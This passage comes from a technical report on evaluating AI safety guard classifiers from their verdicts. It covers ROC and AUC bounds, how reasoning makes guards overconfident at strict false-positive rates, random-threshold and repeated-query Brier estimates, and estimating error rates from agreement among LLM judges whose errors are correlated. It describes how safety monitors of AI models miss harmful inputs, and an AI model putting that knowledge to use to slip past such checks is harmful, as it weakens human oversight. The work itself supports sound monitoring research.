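| WildGuard answers | 16 / 21.2 | 4 / 2.8 | 21 / 6.1 |
| AegisSafety | 35 / 53.4 | 12 / 50.4 | 48 / 22.4 |
| BeaverTails | 32 / 30.7 | 11 / 8.2 | 15 / 8.4 |
| XSTest | 72 / 78.2 | 43 / 55.1 | 0 / 0.0 |
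| SafeRLHF | 11 / 13.0 | 2 / 5.8 | 2 / 1.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 50 / 42.1 | 22 / 14.4 | 29 / 19.0 |
| HarmBench | 27 / 21.2 | 8 / 9.5 | 0 / 0.0 |

Without reasoning, the normal model does much better. At a 1% FPR, its predictions are within 8 points on eight of the nine datasets, with errors in both directions. The exception is AegisSafety, where the prediction is 18 points too low at 1% and 38 points too low at 0.1%. That dataset has only about 127 harmless prompts, so an FPR of 0.1% means no false alarms. With reasoning, the predictions are 7 to 26 points too high on the six datasets where the guard still caught more than a tenth of the harmful inputs at a 5% FPR.

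The normal model can also fail for guards that do not reason, such as the two versions of PromptGuard, which are small classifiers that read the prompt once. The older version had an AUC of 0.987, which under the normal model would imply a TPR of 79% at an FPR of 1%, but its actual TPR was 21.2%. The newer version had an AUC of 0.98, which would imply 72%, but it reached 97.5%. The older version's curve cannot be concave, because a concave curve with a TPR of 21.2% at an FPR of 1% has an AUC of at most 0.976. Some harmless prompts must have received higher scores than most of the attacks. An evaluator who had only the verdicts from one looser threshold could not have detected this.

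### How reasoning pushes scores to the extremes

The fine-tuned guard's TPR at an FPR of 1%, averaged over the nine datasets and weighted by size, was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. Its accuracy at the default threshold was higher with reasoning, at 80.6% compared with 76.9%. Someone comparing only verdicts would therefore have chosen to let the guard reason, and would have lost almost two thirds of the detections at an FPR of 1%.

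Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning also lowered the average TPR at a 1% false positive rate for all eight other models they tested on safety data without fine-tuning. The loss ranged from about 2 points for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to 24 points for QwQ-32B and K2-Think. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B widened the gap by lowering its TPR 15.7 points with reasoning and raising it 8.2 points without reasoning.

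Their explanation is that reasoning makes the model overconfident. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned guard's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for inputs it misclassified. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and scores for misclassified inputs tended to be less extreme. To track the change, the researchers stopped the reasoning after each token, the unit of text that a language model generates, and recorded the probability of "Unsafe". For one harmless ToxicChat prompt, the probability rose from 9% to 99%.

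The average over all false positives also rose steadily during the reasoning, but the way false positives are selected weakens this evidence. A false positive is by definition a harmless input whose score ended above 0.5, and selecting such inputs would produce some rise even if reasoning moved scores up and down at random. The comparison of all scores with and without reasoning does not have this problem. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) gives independent support from models that answer questions about images, in which reasoning raised confidence measures based on token probabilities whether or not the answer was correct.

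If reasoning moved every score closer to 0 or 1 but kept their order, the TPR at an FPR of 1% would stay the same, because it depends only on the order. An overconfident model can still rank inputs well. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, Qwen3Guard's largest model had the best average ranking of 13 guard models, although it made many more errors with over 90% confidence than their own guard did. Reasoning lowers the TPR at an FPR of 1% when it moves some harmless inputs to the very top, because the highest-scoring 1% of harmless inputs determine the threshold, and the classifier misses every harmful input that scores below it. The normal model could reproduce the fine-tuned guard's ToxicChat results at both the guard's own threshold and an FPR of 1% only if the harmless scores had more than twice the spread of the harmful ones.

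Reasoning can also improve how a model ranks its highest-scoring examples. Chegini and colleagues also tested hallucination detection, in which a model decides whether an answer is faithful to a source text. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B's TPR at an FPR of 1% was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Its verdicts with reasoning had an FPR of 2.4%, so few confident false alarms pushed the threshold up. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised the TPR to 79.2%, but an outsider can do this only if the service returns scores in both modes.

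### Scores with too few levels

Inputs that get the same score also can't be ranked against each other. Suppose the example guard gives a score of 1 to everything it flags and 0 to everything else. Even if its vendor published every score, a customer would learn nothing beyond the verdicts. No threshold would give an FPR between 0 and 5%, so the strictest useful setting would still raise 495 false alarms per 10,000 prompts.

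Real guards come close to this. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), a study of guard models for text and images, found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were 0 or 1. At an FPR of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its detections. Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, reads the input once and returns a score without reasoning. Its scores were spread more evenly and had a calibration error of 4.3%.

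Text guards whose verdicts earn similar F1 scores can still differ widely at a strict FPR. In an earlier comparison, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), a small classifier called LeanGuard reached an average F1 of 82.9 and a reasoning guard three times its size reached 82.05. At an FPR of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful inputs and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The two guards also differ in architecture, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from reasoning. The tests by Chegini and colleagues are better evidence on that point because they switch reasoning on and off in the same model.

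A vendor without access to token probabilities might ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B and compared the stated numbers with the token probabilities from the same prompts. The table gives the average TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Source of the score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
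| Confidence stated in words | 10.0% | 15.5% |

The stated numbers gave a TPR of zero on five of the nine datasets without reasoning and on four with it. The two kinds of score generally ranked the inputs in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. The researchers attribute the zeros to the small number of values that the model tends to state. For example, if the model states the highest confidence for 3% of harmless inputs, the only threshold that keeps the FPR at or below 1% is one that flags nothing. With reasoning, however, the stated numbers did better than token probabilities on three datasets, including OpenAI Moderation, where they reached 29.0% against 6.7%.

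Stated confidence can also carry little information even when it varies. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that reasoning models' confidence in their answers averaged 93.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. This narrow range would not matter if confidence were usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but its AUC for separating them was 0.57, which is close to chance.

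### Measuring the stricter threshold

These results suggest that extrapolating from a 5% false positive rate to 1% is too unreliable to decide a purchase, at least for guards that reason. An evaluator who has only verdicts can report the range from the concave floor to the observed TPR, and give the normal estimate as one possibility within it. The actual TPR can still fall below the floor, as it did for the fine-tuned reasoning guard on three datasets.

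If the vendor is willing to help, the simplest solution is to have it set the stricter threshold and then count verdicts as before. The test needs many harmless prompts. A threshold that flags 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts could have a true FPR anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, and reaching the same relative precision at an FPR of 0.1% takes 10,000 prompts. Statisticians have methods for estimating the rate of very rare errors from the extreme scores alone, without assuming how the other scores are distributed. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) uses one to design classifiers that almost never miss a positive case, which is the same problem with the two classes swapped. An evaluator who has only verdicts can't use these methods because they require scores.

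If the vendor offers scores instead, the evaluator should check how many different values they take among the highest-scoring harmless inputs, because rounding alone can make them useless. A service that rounds probabilities to two decimals reports every score above 0.995 as 1.00. If more than 1% of harmless inputs score that high, the published scores can't produce an FPR of 1%, even if the classifier's internal scores can. Publishing the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), avoids this because it spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1, although it can't separate inputs that the classifier itself scores identically. A coarse scale can be good enough if its cutoffs are in the right places. Five levels with cutoffs at FPRs of 5%, 2%, 1% and 0.1% would be more useful to a customer who needs a strict threshold than a hundred levels that put 3% of harmless prompts in the top one.

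## Recovering graded information by changing thresholds or repeating queries

A service that withholds its scores may still have a documented setting that changes its verdicts. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a strict mode and a loose mode. Other guards are language models that sample their answers, so the same prompt can be flagged on one try and passed on the next. In both cases an evaluator can collect more than one verdict per prompt, which may narrow the bounds on the AUC or allow an estimate of the Brier score.

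### Several operating points

Suppose the vendor of the example guard offers three settings, and an evaluator runs the same labeled prompts through each.

| Setting | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Default | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Loose | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The strict setting allows a direct comparison with the rival guard, which has a TPR of 0.75 at the same FPR. The extra points also say more about the AUC, because the ROC curve has to pass through all of them. Between two neighboring points, the curve can't fall below the height of the left one or rise above the height of the right one. If the points are (f₁, t₁) to (f_K, t_K) in order of FPR, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) added at the ends, then

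Σ (fᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ) × tᵢ ≤ AUC ≤ Σ (fᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ) × tᵢ₊₁.

The gap between the two limits is the total area of the rectangles between neighboring points. The three settings give four rectangles, with areas of 0.007, 0.007, 0.012 and 0.016. The default setting alone gives two, with areas of 0.045 and 0.095.

| Assumption | AUC from the default setting | AUC from all three settings |
|---|---|---|
| All settings are thresholds on one score | 0.855 to 0.995 | 0.948 to 0.990 |
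| In addition, the curve is concave | 0.925 to 0.990 | 0.969 to 0.984 |

The limits for a concave curve come from the same construction as for one operating point, except that the upper limit now uses a line through each of the three points. The best slopes for these lines are 11, 2 and 1/6.

A further setting helps most if it splits the largest rectangle. Results from Chegini and colleagues show how much the position of the settings matters. For the language model Qwen2.5-7B, used as a safety classifier without reasoning, they report the AUC and the TPR at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 15%. These three points can stand in for three settings. The limits in the next table were calculated from those rates for this report.

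| Dataset | TPR at 1%, 5% and 15% FPR | Limits without concavity | Limits with concavity | Published AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.497, 0.831, 0.953 | 0.913–0.984 | 0.948–0.973 | 0.969 |
| WildGuard answers | 0.167, 0.316, 0.444 | 0.416–0.909 | 0.662–0.779 | 0.740 |

On the WildGuard answers, more than half of the harmful texts score below the loosest of the three thresholds. The verdicts don't show how those texts rank against the 85% of harmless texts that also score below that threshold, so the limits stay wide.

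Using several settings also lets evaluators test assumptions that they can't test with one operating point. If all the settings are thresholds on one score, the looser settings must flag every prompt that the strict one flags. Exceptions mean that the settings change something else, such as the categories the service checks, or that the verdicts vary at random. If an operating point lies clearly below the line between its neighbors, the curve is not concave. Under the equal-variance normal model, d′ should be the same at every setting, and for the example guard it is 2.94, 2.93 and 2.90. Such agreement supports the model only within the range the settings cover. QwQ-32B's results on XSTest matched the normal model's prediction at an FPR of 3% but fell far short of it at 1%.

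### A random threshold for each prompt

If customers can set the threshold to any probability, verdicts alone are enough to estimate the Brier score. The Brier score is an average of charges over all thresholds, so an evaluator can sample thresholds instead of trying them all. For each labeled prompt, the evaluator

1. draws a threshold c uniformly between 0 and 1,
2. sets the service to that threshold and requests a verdict,
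3. records a charge of 0 if the verdict is correct, 2c if it is a false positive, and 2(1 − c) if it is a miss.

The average charge is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score, meaning it is correct on average over the random draws. Suppose a harmful prompt has a hidden score of 0.7. The guard misses it only if the threshold c is above 0.7, which happens 30% of the time. In those cases c averages 0.85 and the charge averages 0.30. The expected charge is therefore 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09, which equals (0.7 − 1)².

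One query per prompt is enough to estimate the Brier score if the threshold is chosen at random for each prompt. Sets A and B, the two invented sets of scores behind the same 30 verdicts, have Brier scores of 0.023 and 0.249. With one such query for each of the 30 prompts, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.017 for set A and 0.057 for set B. That is usually accurate enough to tell the two guards apart, which is impossible with any number of queries at a threshold of 0.5.

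If a service allows only certain thresholds, such as the ten at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the average charge over all ten is exactly the Brier score the guard would have if it rounded its scores to the nearest tenth. For example, a harmful prompt with a score of 0.73 has a squared error of 0.09 instead of 0.073. If the threshold applies to a whole account and can't be set for each request, the evaluator can divide the prompts at random into ten batches and run each at a different threshold.

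Other proper scoring rules require changing only the penalties. For the log score, the penalty for a miss at threshold c is 1/c, and the expected penalty for the harmful prompt with a score of 0.7 is −ln 0.7, or 0.357. The estimate becomes very noisy if the guard gives some harmful prompts scores near 0, because a miss at a very low threshold adds a very large penalty.

### The random price of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak

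Economists have long used the same idea to find out what people think something is worth. In the mechanism of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, which *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) describes as widely used in behavioral experiments, a buyer states a value and the experimenter draws a random price. If the stated value is at least as high as the price, the buyer gets the product and pays the drawn price. Overstating the value can only add purchases at prices above what the product is worth to the buyer, and understating it can only lose purchases at or below that worth, so the buyer does best by stating the true value.

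*Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) applies the mechanism to probabilities. A subject reports a probability r, and the experimenter draws a number z uniformly between 0 and 1. If r is below z, the subject wins a prize with probability z. Otherwise, in the simplest case, the subject wins the prize if the event happens. With y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it doesn't, the chance of winning is

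r × y + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + y)/2 − (r − y)²/2.

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is half the Brier score. The random number corresponds to the threshold, and betting on the event corresponds to a flag. The experimenter wants an honest report and the evaluator of a guard wants to measure existing scores, but the arithmetic is the same. The arithmetic also means that a vendor who expects such a test can't improve the expected result by replacing honest probabilities with exaggerated ones.

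A variant turns the Brier score into an ordinary error rate. In the experiment in *M Equilibrium* (2018), a stated belief counts as correct if it is closer to the outcome than at least one of two uniform random numbers. A stated probability of 0.7 for an event that happens is incorrect only if both numbers are above 0.7, which has probability 0.3² = 0.09. To apply this to a guard, the evaluator draws two thresholds for each prompt and uses the lower one if the prompt is harmful and the higher one if it is harmless. The share of wrong verdicts then estimates the Brier score, and the exact confidence intervals for counts apply. This estimate is less precise than the one from the graded charges. For 1,000 harmful prompts that all score 0.7, the 95% margin is about 0.018, compared with 0.010 for the graded charges.

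### Thresholds have to be probabilities

Both versions assume that the threshold is on the same scale as the probability that the prompt is harmful, but many settings are not. A service might have a dial from 0 to 1 on which position d corresponds to a probability of d². It would then flag a harmful prompt with a probability of 0.7 at every position below 0.837. An evaluator who draws dial positions uniformly and applies penalties of 2d for false flags and 2(1 − d) for misses would measure (0.837 − 1)², or 0.027, instead of (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09.

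If the vendor documents how the dial relates to probability, the evaluator can draw c uniformly and set the dial to the square root of c. Without that information, the procedure still gives a Brier score for the dial position treated as a probability. A customer can use that score to judge whether it is safe to read the dial that way, but not how good the guard's internal probabilities are. Settings named "low", "medium" and "high" allow neither calculation, but they can still narrow the limits on the AUC, which depend only on the order of the scores.

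### Two verdicts on the same prompt

Some guards have no adjustable threshold but can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Suppose a guard flags a harmful prompt with probability 0.7 each time it receives it. Let X be 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, and let y be 1 because the prompt is harmful. Grading a single verdict as if it were a probability gives a squared error of (X − y)², which is 1 when the guard passes the prompt and 0 when it flags it. This error averages 0.30, while the squared error of the probability itself is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The difference of 0.21 is the variance of the verdict, 0.7 × 0.3.

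A second, independent verdict removes this error. The product

(X₁ − y)(X₂ − y)

is 1 if both verdicts are wrong and 0 otherwise. The probability of two wrong verdicts is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. An evaluator can therefore send every prompt twice and count the share of prompts on which the guard is wrong both times. That share is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score of the guard's flagging probabilities.

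Averaging the verdicts before squaring the error works less well because, with k verdicts, the result is too high by 0.21/k in the example, or 0.105 for two. With more than two verdicts, it is better to apply the product to every pair and average the products. If w of the k verdicts are wrong, this gives an estimate of w(w − 1)/(k(k − 1)). Three wrong verdicts out of ten give 6/90, or 0.067.

Grading single verdicts can also reverse a ranking. The average error is then the absolute difference between the flagging probability and the outcome, which favors exaggerated probabilities. On prompts with a 70% chance of being harmful, a calibrated guard that flags 70% of the time has an average error of 0.42, while an overconfident guard that always flags has 0.30. Averaging two verdicts before taking the squared error lowers the calibrated guard's error to 0.315, which is still worse than the overconfident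 guard's.

### Uses in language models

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) needed the two-draw method in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* because their language model has no probabilities to grade. Ordinary language models calculate a probability for every possible next token, but theirs generates a vector that stands for several tokens at once, so an evaluator can only sample its output. They draw two outputs, count how many match the real text, and subtract 1 if the two outputs match each other. For yes-or-no outputs, this score equals 1 − 2(X₁ − y)(X₂ − y), which contains the same product with its sign reversed so that higher is better.

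To check the measure, they also applied it to conventional models, whose probabilities they knew. Their summary score, which combines results for sequences of one to four tokens, had a correlation of −0.966 with the usual log loss across models and stages of training. The score therefore ranked the models almost exactly as log loss did, although it used only samples.

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) use the same estimate for training in *this-that-model-1.0*. Their model chooses among options that a program declares in advance, for example to decide whether a command is safe to run. For training examples with a single observed outcome, they sample 32 answers and calculate an unbiased Brier reward from the matches. With two answers, their formula is the same as that of Shao and colleagues.

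Cheng and colleagues left the Brier scores blank, as unobservable, for three of the hosted language models in their main comparison, including GPT-5.6, because those models returned no token probabilities. Repeated queries could have produced numbers for them, but these would have measured how often each model gives a particular answer, which need not match the probability it assigns to that answer internally.

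*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) corrects for the same sampling error when comparing a confidence score with f, the share of k sampled answers that are correct. It subtracts f(1 − f)/(k − 1) from the squared difference. This correction depends only on the sampled answers, so it is the same for every confidence score and doesn't change their ranking. But when repeated verdicts are used to estimate a guard's own probability, the correction differs between guards, and an evaluator who omits it can rank them wrongly, as in the example with the honest and the overconfident guard.

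### Why the log score needs an open-ended number of queries

No fixed number of verdicts gives an unbiased estimate of the log score. If p is the probability of a flag, a particular sequence of n verdicts containing k flags has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. An estimation rule assigns a number to each sequence, and its average is the sum of those numbers weighted by these probabilities, which is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The Brier penalty (1 − p)² is a polynomial of degree 2, so two verdicts is the minimum for an unbiased estimate of it. The log penalty −ln p is not a polynomial, since it grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no estimation rule can have it as its average.

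An estimate adjusted to avoid infinite values is still biased. van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and efficient log-likelihood estimation with inverse binomial sampling*, consider a common adjustment that adds 1 to both the number of matches and the number of draws. For the harmful prompt with a flagging probability of 0.7, the log penalty estimated from two verdicts would then average 0.269, while the true value is 0.357. They warn that such errors can reverse a comparison between models.

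Their solution is to keep drawing until the first correct answer. If it comes on draw K, the estimate is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1),

or 0 if the first draw is correct. The term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k draws are all wrong, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The average is therefore the sum of (1 − p)ᵏ/k over all k, which is the series for −ln p. The method takes 1/p queries on average, so a harmful prompt that the guard flags once in a thousand tries would take about 1,000. If the guard never flags it, the queries never end, which fits a log penalty that is infinite.

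### When repetition adds nothing

If a guard always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, the share of prompts with two wrong verdicts equals the error rate. The same is true if the service stores its first answer and returns it again.

The rate at which two verdicts on the same prompt disagree shows how much repetition can contribute. If a guard flags a prompt with probability p, two independent verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the error in the single-verdict grade. The two-draw estimate is therefore the ordinary error rate minus half the disagreement rate.

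For a reasoning guard, this difference can be tiny. In the ResponseGuard study, Na had GuardReasoner-VL-3B write its chain of reasoning five times for each input. Two independent chains led to different verdicts on 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of image inputs. If such a guard were wrong on 10% of text inputs, sending each one twice would change the estimate only from 0.10 to 0.0875. Repetition would also do little to rank the inputs, because most would get the same verdict every time. Na takes the stable verdicts as a sign that the chain may largely justify a decision the model has already reached, but notes that the comparison with ResponseGuard is not a controlled test of this.

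A stable verdict can still be wrong. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* that training which rewards only correct answers gives every wrong answer a reward of zero. A model can then learn to repeat one wrong answer, and the repetition makes that answer look as confident as a right one.

### Frequency and confidence

Even when verdicts vary, the frequency of flags may not equal the probability the model assigns to "unsafe", because it also depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a language model's output is. At temperature T, the chance of each output is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. The table shows the effect on a harmful prompt for which the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "unsafe" and 0.3 to "safe".

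| Temperature | Frequency of flags | Average of the two-draw estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.157 |

The estimate matches the model's own probability only at a temperature of 1. At other temperatures, a Brier score computed from it correctly grades the flagging frequencies that users would see, but not the hidden scores. An evaluator should therefore report the temperature or, if the service doesn't disclose it, describe the result as a Brier score for flagging frequencies.

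When a service samples directly from the model's probabilities, repeating a query a few times recovers much of the graded information. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimated the probabilities that the language model OLMo-7B gave to the next token of known texts. The correlation was 0.71 with one draw per text, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with 16. A guard that writes out its reasoning first is a harder case, because the frequency of flags then depends on randomness in both the reasoning and the final word.

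A model's stated confidence is yet another quantity. Yu and colleagues sampled answers from a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to state its confidence. The model stated different confidences for answers with the same meaning, and these confidences did not track how often the sampled answers agreed. Token probability, answer frequency and stated confidence can each be given a Brier score, but a good score for one does not imply a good score for the others.

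### Asking the guard to be more certain

Customers who write the instructions for a prompted guard can also tell it to flag a text only if it is at least, say, 90% certain that the text is unsafe. Chegini and colleagues tested such instructions with levels from 60% to 99%. With reasoning and a level of 90%, QwQ-32B's TPR on ToxicChat at an FPR of 1% rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, and that of K2-Think, another reasoning model, rose from 35.9% to 55.0%. The instruction had less effect when the models did not reason first, but they still generally did better without reasoning at an FPR of 1%.

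Chegini and colleagues used token probabilities as scores and set the threshold on those scores separately for each version of the instruction. The gains therefore mean that the new wording made the scores rank the texts better at strict thresholds. They do not show that the verdicts became stricter by the right amount, that a request for 90% certainty works like a threshold of 0.9, or that a customer could trace the ROC curve by changing the percentage in the instruction.

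Each wording in effect creates a new classifier with its own scores, so operating points from different wordings can lie on different ROC curves. The AUC limits derived from several settings of one classifier don't apply to such a mixture. Random thresholds can fail for a similar reason. They work only if each text has a single switching point, with the guard flagging the text at every level below it and passing the text at every level above it. The average loss is then the Brier score of the switching points, which serve as confidence scores inferred from the guard's verdicts. If a guard flags a text at 90% but passes it at 70%, the text has no such point, and the average loss can't be interpreted as a Brier score.

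An evaluator can check for such reversals by running the same labeled texts at several levels. Even if the evaluator finds many, the FPR and TPR at each level are valid measurements of that version of the guard, and a customer can choose the version whose errors do the least harm. Choosing the best of many versions on one test set makes the chosen version look better than it is, so the final figures should come from texts that weren't used to choose it.

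## Judging verdicts when correct labels are missing

Random thresholds and repeated queries can make up for missing scores, but only on prompts with known labels. Live traffic has no labels, and privacy rules may prevent anyone from adding them. An operator can instead compare the verdicts of several classifiers, train another model to predict which verdicts are wrong, or count the decisions that users overturn on appeal. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the labels.

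### Estimating error rates from agreement

Accurate guards tend to agree because they all respond to harm in the prompt. If nothing else makes them agree, how often they agree shows how accurate they are.

Let J be the TPR minus the FPR, which is 0 for a guard that flags at random and 1 for a perfect guard. Assume that the guards' errors are *conditionally independent*. This means that, among harmful prompts, a miss by one guard makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely, and that the same holds for false alarms among harmless prompts. With π for the prevalence, the share of all prompts that two guards both flag is then

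π × TPR₁ × TPR₂ + (1 − π) × FPR₁ × FPR₂.

If the two guards' verdicts were unrelated, this share would equal the product of their overall flag rates. Subtracting that product leaves the covariance of the verdicts:

c₁₂ = π(1 − π) × J₁ × J₂.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, prove this formula for verdicts coded as +1 and −1, which makes the covariance four times as large. An operator can calculate the left side from the verdicts alone. A third guard gives two more equations of the same form, and combining all three removes J₂ and J₃:

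J₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / (c₂₃ × π(1 − π)).

Suppose the example guard (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.05), its rival (0.75 and 0.01) and a third guard (0.60 and 0.10) screen the same traffic, of which 10% is harmful. The covariance between verdicts is 0.0566 for the example guard and its rival, 0.0383 for the example guard and the third guard, and 0.0333 for the rival and the third guard. Multiplying the first two covariances and dividing by the last gives 0.065. Dividing that by 0.1 × 0.9 gives 0.72, and the square root is 0.85, the example guard's true J.

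The unknown prevalence cancels out when two guards are compared, so the example guard's J is c₁₃/c₂₃ = 1.15 times its rival's. The flag rates also limit what the prevalence can be. For any assumed prevalence π, a guard's TPR is its flag rate plus (1 − π) × J, its FPR is its flag rate minus π × J, and both must lie between 0 and 1. Here all three guards meet this condition only if the prevalence is between 8.0% and 12.5%, which puts the example guard's J between 0.77 and 0.94. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) estimates the prevalence itself, either from how three classifiers' verdicts vary together or by trying possible values and keeping the one that best fits all the verdicts.

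Flipping the sign of every guard's J would leave the covariances unchanged, so the covariances alone cannot determine which set of signs is correct. Parisi and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming that most of the classifiers do better than chance.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a procedure for estimating raters' error rates without correct labels. It starts from a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each rater's error rates from those labels, uses the error rates to improve the labels, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The result can depend on the starting guess. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different prevalences. There are then six unknowns (four error rates and two prevalences) and six independent frequencies,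 three from each population.

Hui and Walter's method also requires each test to have the same error rates in both populations. This is doubtful for guards, because their false positive rate depends on the kinds of harmless prompts users write.

### When guards share errors

Guards with similar training data are likely to fail on the same prompts. The formula then treats their shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. Suppose the rival misses every harmful prompt that the example guard misses, and the example guard flags every harmless prompt that the rival flags. Each guard's own error rates stay the same. An operator who knows that the prevalence is 10% would get these estimates:

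| Guard | True J | Estimated J, independent errors | Estimated J, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example guard | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Rival | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Third guard | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The two guards that fail together look better than they are, and the guard that fails independently looks worse.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) reports how often each combination of verdicts occurred when GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 judged whether 1,000 responses were toxic. Expert labels give the true error rates and a prevalence of 65%, so the estimates below can be checked against them. These estimates are new calculations that use only the verdicts and the assumption of independence.

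| Judge | True TPR | Estimated TPR | True FPR | Estimated FPR | True J | Estimated J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Claude 2 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

The method ranks the judges correctly but makes all three look much better than they are. It also estimates the prevalence at about 51%. Supplying the true prevalence makes the estimates of J slightly worse (0.87, 0.83 and 0.34) and gives GPT-4 Turbo an impossible FPR of −5%, which would alert an operator to the problem. An operator who didn't know the prevalence would see no sign of a problem, because a model with three judges has seven unknowns to fit seven independent frequencies, and here it fits them exactly.

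The judges often made the same mistakes. They unanimously passed 14.2% of the toxic responses, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have unanimously passed 4.5%. They unanimously flagged 4.3% of the harmless responses, compared with 0.3% expected from independent judges.

Chen and colleagues prove that without assuming that the judges are independent, or having outside information about their accuracy, the verdicts are compatible with any prevalence of toxic texts from 0 to 100%. This is because the judges might all be responding to something unrelated to toxicity, in which case their verdicts would follow the same pattern in toxic and harmless texts. With expert labels to set lower limits on each judge's accuracy, they could bound the prevalence between 47% and 74% without assuming independence, a wide range that includes the true value.

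### Adding more judges

With four or more classifiers, the independence model can fail to fit the data, so an operator can check the fit for signs that the assumption is wrong. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested how well such checks work. They simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to give the same result in sick patients, under 504 combinations of conditions. Assuming independence overstated the TPR of the two related tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points. The usual checks missed the poor overall fit in 26% to 36% of the simulated datasets. They identified the related pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly flagged the two unrelated tests in 50% to 65% of cases.

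Judges that tend to err on the same items also provide less information than the same number of independent judges. The correction for prompts that share a template also works for judges, so n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two responses and compared their errors. For ten judges based on five open-weight models, ρ was 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

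Stronger models also made correlated errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs from a general benchmark. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the correlation was 0.60, and their majority vote was right on 68% of pairs, below the individual judges' average of 71%.

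For the same reason, unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would be right over 99.9% of the time. Dawid and Skene's procedure and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and an independent panel's.

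An operator might instead pick one strong model as the judge and treat its answers as the correct labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this overstates the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because wrong answers they share with the judge count as correct. It understates the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge marks some of their correct answers as wrong.

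Agreement between judges is safer for finding prompts worth checking than for estimating error rates. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure each judge's accuracy and the errors that judges share. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that a judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection can only come from trusted labels. Some prompts may have no correct label, and Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, notes that this may be true of comments on which human raters genuinely disagree.

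### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

Another approach is to learn from labeled datasets what a guard's mistakes look like, then search for similar cases in live traffic. Faulkner and colleagues built CorrectGuard for operators whose staff may not read users' prompts. A second model receives a prompt and the guard's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is correct. It doesn't need the guard's scores. The method relies on the guard's mistakes on live traffic being similar to those on the labeled data.

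To test this, the researchers ran three guards on 13 public datasets and recorded which verdicts matched the labels. They then held out each dataset in turn, trained or prompted the second model with examples from the other 12, and tested it on the one it had not seen. The baseline was to trust every verdict, which is right exactly as often as the guard itself. They tried four kinds of second model:

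- GPT-5.4, prompted with ten labeled examples
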